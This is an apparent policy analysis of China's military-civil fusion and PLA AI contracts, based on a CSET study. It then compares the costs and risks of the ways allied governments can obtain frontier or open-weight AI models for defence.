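Military-civil fusion is China's policy of bringing civilian companies and universities into the development of military technology. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, mainly to help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. He wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on civilian technology, and wants private firms to compete for defence contracts.

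American writers often treat this policy as proof that Chinese AI companies already work closely with the military. Generous and colleagues, for example, claim there is "a tight integration between AI companies and the PLA".

The best public test of this claim is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, used language models to extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They identified 1,560 winners and studied the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

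| Type of supplier | Number | Disclosed contract value | Share of that value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9m | 63% | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8m | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4m | 11% | $161,438 |

Companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies won most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, the most successful company in the non-state group, won 20. Two-thirds of the non-state companies were founded after 2010, so the PLA is buying from newer firms as well as its traditional suppliers.

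The results give much weaker support to claims about frontier AI companies, because the study counts drones, robots, simulators and logistics systems as AI, along with language models. The three leading non-state companies mainly sell speech processing, satellite data analysis and drones. Their success shows that the PLA buys civilian technology, but not that China's leading developers of general-purpose models work closely with the armed forces.

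The sample also excludes classified contracts, and the notices that gave a price totalled only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. In an earlier study, from 2021, CSET judged that the PLA spent roughly as much on AI as the American military did. Some companies that report no state ownership almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues therefore warn against treating the sample as representative.

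The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, but notes that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. On the public record, frontier developers are closer to the military in the United States than in China. The Chinese record is harder to check because officials publish less and the press is less free to investigate.

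The PLA may not need a close relationship with these developers. Several of them publish their model weights, so the military can download a model and adapt it without signing a contract. "Tight integration" therefore poorly describes what is known about the companies, but this does not mean the PLA lacks their technology.

### How China steers its AI companies

Chinese officials have many ways to influence an AI company without owning it. They can review its cybersecurity, restrict its use of data, decide which projects get public computing power and require it to register its models. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that a takeover could drive away the engineers and weaken the commercial incentives that made the companies successful. It expects Beijing to consider harsher measures only in cases such as a crisis over Taiwan or a leading lab's refusal to follow official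 guidance on military work.

The Chinese state also funds part of the AI industry. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). Officials are pressing large state-owned companies to invest in computing, and China's latest five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing services. This gives officials influence over private developers that need computing power.

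China's controls on AI staff are less formal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Such advice may protect secrets, but it also makes it harder for researchers to work with foreign colleagues and may prompt some talented engineers to leave for good.

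American developers could not stop the PLA's AI work by refusing to supply it, because China has its own models. Restrictions on chips hinder that work more. But the United States would struggle to keep chips from the PLA by sanctioning only the traditional arms companies, because most of the private firms and research institutions in the CSET sample are not under American sanctions and could pass technology on to it.

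### The choice for a country without a leading AI company

| Choice | Cost to the government | Capability gap | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy American | Low, because other customers share the development cost | None, unless access is restricted | The company or the US government cuts off supply |
| Run open-weight models | Millions for software and support, plus computers | Some months | The best ones are Chinese |
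| Fund a national company | Billions a year to compete at the frontier | Some months or more | The company falls behind or needs a rescue |
| Pool with allies | Billions a year, shared | Potentially small, but only after years | Partners disagree over control |

**Buying from American companies** is the cheapest way to get the best models, because commercial customers and investors have already paid for their development. But a foreign government is a small customer with little influence, and the United States can restrict exports even when the company wants to sell. Contracts with two American developers protect the buyer if one fails, but not if US officials restrict both.

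Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work gave allies another reason to worry, but there is little evidence that it changed their policies. France signed its framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025, two months before the exclusion. TNW attributes Europe's search for alternatives to doubts about President Trump's commitment to the continent's security. Anthropic could still sell to allied governments, but an allied arms company that works on Pentagon contracts may now have to keep Claude out of that work, whatever its own government prefers.

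The temporary American restriction on Fable 5 is probably a more serious warning to allies, because it applied to a public model. The Cairo Review predicts that such interventions will lead more foreign governments and companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which US officials cannot withdraw. That is plausible for ordinary office work, but a NATO member would have strong security reasons not to use a Chinese model in a command system.

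Doubleword's £2 million contract shows how little it can cost a government to start running open-weight models, although it also needs computers to run them on. As Grogan argues, no supplier can withdraw a copy the government already has, which makes an open-weight model a sound backup. But a country that never buys frontier models would always be some months behind the frontier.

**Funding a national company.** Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a very large amount for a European startup but only about a fortieth of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. It released another downloadable model in October 2026 (Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA, donnant aux sociétés plus de contrôle* (2026)). The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that relies on Mistral's published models will be further behind the frontier than one willing to use any open model.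 In return, it gets a supplier that is subject to its own law, can train models on military data and can put engineers on classified work.

A company at the frontier would cost far more. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or about $25 billion a year. Britain plans to spend £298 billion on its armed forces over four years, an average of £74.5 billion a year. At the exchange rate in the American market note:

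$25 billion ≈ £18.5 billion, or about 25 per cent of Britain's yearly defence spending.

Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving its customers, so training alone would cost less. Even if training cost half that figure, a British government would be unlikely to pay for it from the defence budget.

**Pooling with allies.** If five countries shared the full cost equally, each would pay about £3.7 billion a year, or 5 per cent of Britain's defence spending. That is affordable, but they would have to agree on where to build the computers, which companies get the work and who can veto a military use. The dispute over Arcadia suggests agreeing would be difficult even for close allies. A partnership that included the United States, as Belfield proposes, could start with much better technology but would leave the other members exposed to changes in American policy.

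Most countries would do best to buy American models for the hardest tasks and keep a tested open-weight model ready on their own machines. A national company makes more sense in France, where Mistral already has commercial customers. Allies can start to pool their efforts more cheaply by agreeing on common standards for military data. According to the German notes on Arcadia, whatever Germany builds will have to exchange information with the French system.
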